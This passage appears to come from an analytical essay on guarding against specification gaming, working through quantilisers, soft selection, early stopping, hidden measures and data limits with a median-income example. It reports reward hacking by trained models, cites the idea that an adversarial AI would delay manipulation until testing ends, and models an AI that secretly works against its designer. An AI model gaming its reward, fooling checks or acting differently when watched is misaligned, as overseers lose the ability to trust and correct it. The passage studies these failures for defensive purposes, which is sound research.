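The bound is useful only for harm that is rarer than q. If 2 per cent of ordinary budgets cut benefits for the poor to pay for tax cuts for middle earners, and these budgets produce the highest medians, a quantiliser with q at 1 per cent will always choose one of them.

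Repeated decisions weaken the bound too. Suppose officials have a one-in-100 chance of making a particular benefit cut in any year, independently of other years, and the cut always gives the best median. The chance that they would make it three years running is one in a million, but a quantiliser that decides each year separately could do so every time. MIRI notes that Taylor found poor behaviour in repeated games. Quantilising over whole three-year plans would limit the chance of three cuts to one in 10,000, but the designer would then need to know how likely officials are to choose each plan. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where such trusted distributions are supposed to come from.

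According to *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019), the quantiliser's guarantee holds when the hidden effects of a plan can be much worse than the proxy indicates but not much better. If they can be extremely good as well as extremely bad, only imitating ordinary behaviour has a guarantee. *when to use quantilization* likewise requires that the system not make large unseen benefits rarer. When the proxy is median income, a budget that doubles the incomes of the poorest tenth may leave it unchanged. That budget is then unlikely to rank in the best 1 per cent, so the quantiliser might never choose it, though officials sometimes would.

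Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to stay upright and move forward, but its proxy measured how far it leaned. A system trained to maximise the proxy leaned forward and fell over. The quantilisers, which imitated the human demonstrations that scored best on the proxy, beat the maximisers on all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q at 1 per cent, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The results are good evidence against maximising a bad proxy, but much weaker evidence that using one at all improves on plain imitation.

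A system asked for any plan that reaches a set median could meet that request by building a maximiser. MIRI argues that a quantiliser can avoid this if plans that hand decisions to a maximiser are rare in the base distribution. That protection will weaken if officials start to rely on optimisers.

### Soft maximisation

Heitzig and Potham use a different kind of randomness in a robot whose objective is a measure of human power. The robot chooses each action with a probability proportional to (−Q)^(−β), where Q is the action's long-term value, which is always negative. With β at 5, as in their grid experiment, an action worth −1 is 32 times as likely as one worth −2. As β grows, the robot approaches ordinary maximisation. They keep β finite partly because their measure may omit some aspects of power, which a maximiser could drive to very bad levels, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

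The equivalent for a median is to choose each plan with probability proportional to its median raised to the power β. Suppose there are 99 harmless plans with a median of 25 and one harmful plan that leaves two of the five people with nothing and has a median of 33.3. The system picks the harmful plan about 4 per cent of the time when β is 5 and 76 per cent of the time when β is 20.

Unlike a quantiliser, this system ignores how unusual a plan is, so its safety depends on how many harmful plans are on its list. There are ten ways to choose which two of five people to strip. If the list includes all ten, the system strips somebody about 30 per cent of the time with β still at 5. If all ten together had a one-in-a-million chance under ordinary behaviour, a quantiliser with q at 1 per cent would strip somebody at most once in 10,000 times.

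Soft selection, which chooses randomly but favours high scores, has shown modest benefits in recent experiments. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot's control model proposes 75 candidate actions and a second program scores them. In one condition, the robot safely completed 53.0 per cent of tasks with soft selection, compared with 48.7 per cent when it always took the top-scoring action and 43.8 per cent with no selection. In another, soft selection gained only 1.3 points over taking the top score. No single degree of softness worked best for every kind of error.

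### Stopping early

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop training on a proxy. The rule treats each objective as a direction in the space of possible behaviours. The angle between two objectives is zero if they rank all behaviours identically, and 90 degrees if they are unrelated. The designer sets an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true objective. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times its steepest possible rate (half that rate if θ is 30 degrees). Further training would worsen at least one objective within θ of the proxy.

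The five-person example roughly illustrates how this works. If the optimiser takes from the richest person first, each unit it moves raises the median by one until the median reaches 25. After that, each unit raises the median by only a third and comes from the two poorest people. A rule that stops when the gain per unit falls below one half would stop just before the poor start to lose. But if the optimiser takes from the poorest person first, the gain per unit is one until the median reaches 25 and exactly one half until it reaches 30. The rule then stops at (0, 10, 30, 30, 30), after the poorest person has lost everything and the next poorest has lost a third.

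In Karwowski and colleagues' simulations, optimising the proxy raised and then lowered the true reward in 19.3 per cent of cases. Their rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. If the designer sets θ too low, the rule may give no protection. For a median, θ would have to account for allocations that no country has ever had, so a designer would struggle to justify any particular value.

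Later methods monitor training for warning signs instead of relying on a limit set in advance. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), researchers trained a language model to score well with a program that predicts human ratings. Stopping when a detector found signs of gaming gave better results than training without this check or penalising the model for moving too far from its original version. *EvalStop* (2026) stops training when the score on a test outside the objective falls several times in a row, and keeps the best earlier version. In simulations whose training curves came from a formula, it wrongly stopped 1.5 per cent of healthy runs. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes signals from inside the model, such as a rapid loss of energy in its final layer.

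Early stopping assumes there is a good point to stop. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for certain ways of selecting a model's answers, the true reward changes direction at most once as selection becomes stricter. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) stresses that this allows the true reward to rise throughout or fall from the beginning, as well as to rise and then fall. When the optimiser starts by taking from the poorer two, the sum of square roots falls immediately, so it is better not to optimise at all.

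### Reporting more measures, or hiding some

A designer could include other quantiles in the objective alongside the median. Suppose 100 people have holdings of 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30, with twenty people at each level. With no restriction, an optimiser can raise the median to 39.2 by leaving 49 people with nothing. If none of the other deciles (the tenth percentile, the twentieth and so on) may fall, the highest possible median is 29.25, and only nine people end up with nothing. These nine rank below the tenth percentile, so the restriction doesn't cover them. Some people between two deciles also lose, because their holdings can fall to the level of the lower decile.

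If the smallest holding must not fall either, the poorest nine keep their 10 units, and the highest median the optimiser can reach drops to 27. The most valuable addition to a median is therefore a measure of the very bottom of the distribution, and further quantiles in the middle add much less.

The designer could instead leave some measures out of the objective and use them only to check the results. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a reward for surface features of its answers, with no penalty for refusing to commit to an answer. The model became wordier, cited more and used more jargon, and its reward rose steadily while its true accuracy fell. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports a similar case from work by Wahi, in which a change to a prompt raised a score for explanation quality from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The model had copied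 the expected wording and was no more precise at finding defects.

A hidden measure becomes somewhat less useful each time the designer acts on it. If the designer rejects every plan that lowers the tenth percentile and asks for another, the search gradually favours plans that don't lower it, including any that harm only the people below it. *Embedded Agency* adds that a system working against its designers has a reason to delay any manipulation until testing is over. Hidden measures are therefore most reliable against an optimiser that pursues its target without modelling the people checking it.

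### When tools multiply faster than checks

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that checks will cover a shrinking part of what AI agents do. In their model, an agent divides limited effort among many aspects of quality and puts too little into those that nobody evaluates. Each new tool adds at least one aspect, and so does each pair of tools that interact. With T tools, the number of aspects is at least

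T + αT(T − 1)/2

where α is the share of pairs that interact. If every pair does, 10 tools produce 55 aspects and 100 tools produce 5,050. A team that builds five checks for each tool covers 50 of the 55 at first but only 500 of the 5,050 later, or about 10 per cent. To keep up, spending on evaluation has to grow with the square of the number of tools.

An AI with a median target might control both benefits and the residence rules that decide who is on the population register. An auditor could check the benefits by looking at the tenth percentile, and the residence rules by counting the people they exclude. Neither check would reveal that the AI had cut benefits for the same people it removed from the register, so that their losses never appeared in the figures.

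The difficulty with using a single overall score is measuring it accurately. In Wang and Huang's model, the designer's goal is itself a single number, a weighted sum of all the aspects of quality, and an agent rewarded for that exact sum would have no reason to neglect any of them. Wang and Huang overlook this when they argue against a single score on the grounds that it gives the agent only one direction in which to improve and loses most of the information about quality.

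Their coverage figure also counts every aspect equally. If a designer can trust the register and the data on holdings, they can tell from the smallest holding whether anyone has lost everything, however many tools the AI used. The argument is strongest where the tools can affect the data. Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will start to degrade their own evaluation.

### Limiting the data and fixing the numbers in advance

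In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) ask how much to delegate to an AI that may secretly work against its designer. Their example is a treatment that helps some patients and harms others. Treating a patient scores 1 if it helps and −1 if it harms, and not treating scores 0. The designer knows only what share of each group of patients would benefit.

As a safeguard, the designer can fix in advance how many people in each group the AI will treat, and let it choose which ones. The designer can also limit the data the AI receives, so that it can tell patients apart less precisely. The table shows the total score for 100 patients, of whom 40 would benefit. In the last row, the AI can identify patients who are certain to benefit from the data it has, but cannot identify any whose chance of benefiting is below 20 per cent.

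| Arrangement | AI shares the designer's goal | AI works against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the AI and treat nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Let the AI decide freely | 40 | −60 |
| Fix the number treated at 40 | 40 | −40 |
| Fix the number at 25 and limit the data | 25 | −15 |

Fixing the number treated reduces the possible damage without reducing the possible benefit. But with unlimited data, any further gain in the best case comes with an equal loss in the worst case. Limiting the data improves this trade-off, since the last row has a possible gain of 25 and a possible loss of 15.

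Which data the designer should restrict depends on whether most patients in the group would benefit from treatment. If most would not, the designer should restrict only data that show clearly who would be harmed, because a hostile AI needs those data, whereas a helpful one needs data that show clearly who would benefit. If most would benefit, the designer would normally treat everyone, and should restrict data that show clearly who would benefit.

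Fudenberg and Liang also find that the designer should rely on the AI first in groups where the chance of benefit is closest to one half. In their hospital example, the chance is 52 per cent for patients aged 18 to 39, 70 per cent for those aged 40 to 75 and 10 per cent for those over 75. As the hospital worries more about the worst case, it stops using the AI first for the oldest group, then for the middle group and last for the youngest.

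The model considers only a single round of decisions and an AI that is either fully on the designer's side or fully against the designer. An AI told to raise a median is somewhere in between, since it neglects people without trying to harm them, and Fudenberg and Liang leave such cases to later work. The designer can still use both safeguards. Suppose the AI has 10 new units to hand out to people holding (10, 15, 20, 25, 30), and the designer reserves half for the poorest two. The highest median the AI can reach is then 25 instead of 27.5, and the poorest two share 5 units they would not otherwise get. The AI has no reason to divide those units fairly, and could give all 5 to the person with 15. The designer could also withhold data on who is close to the median to stop the AI from targeting them, but without income data the AI could not find the poorest person either.
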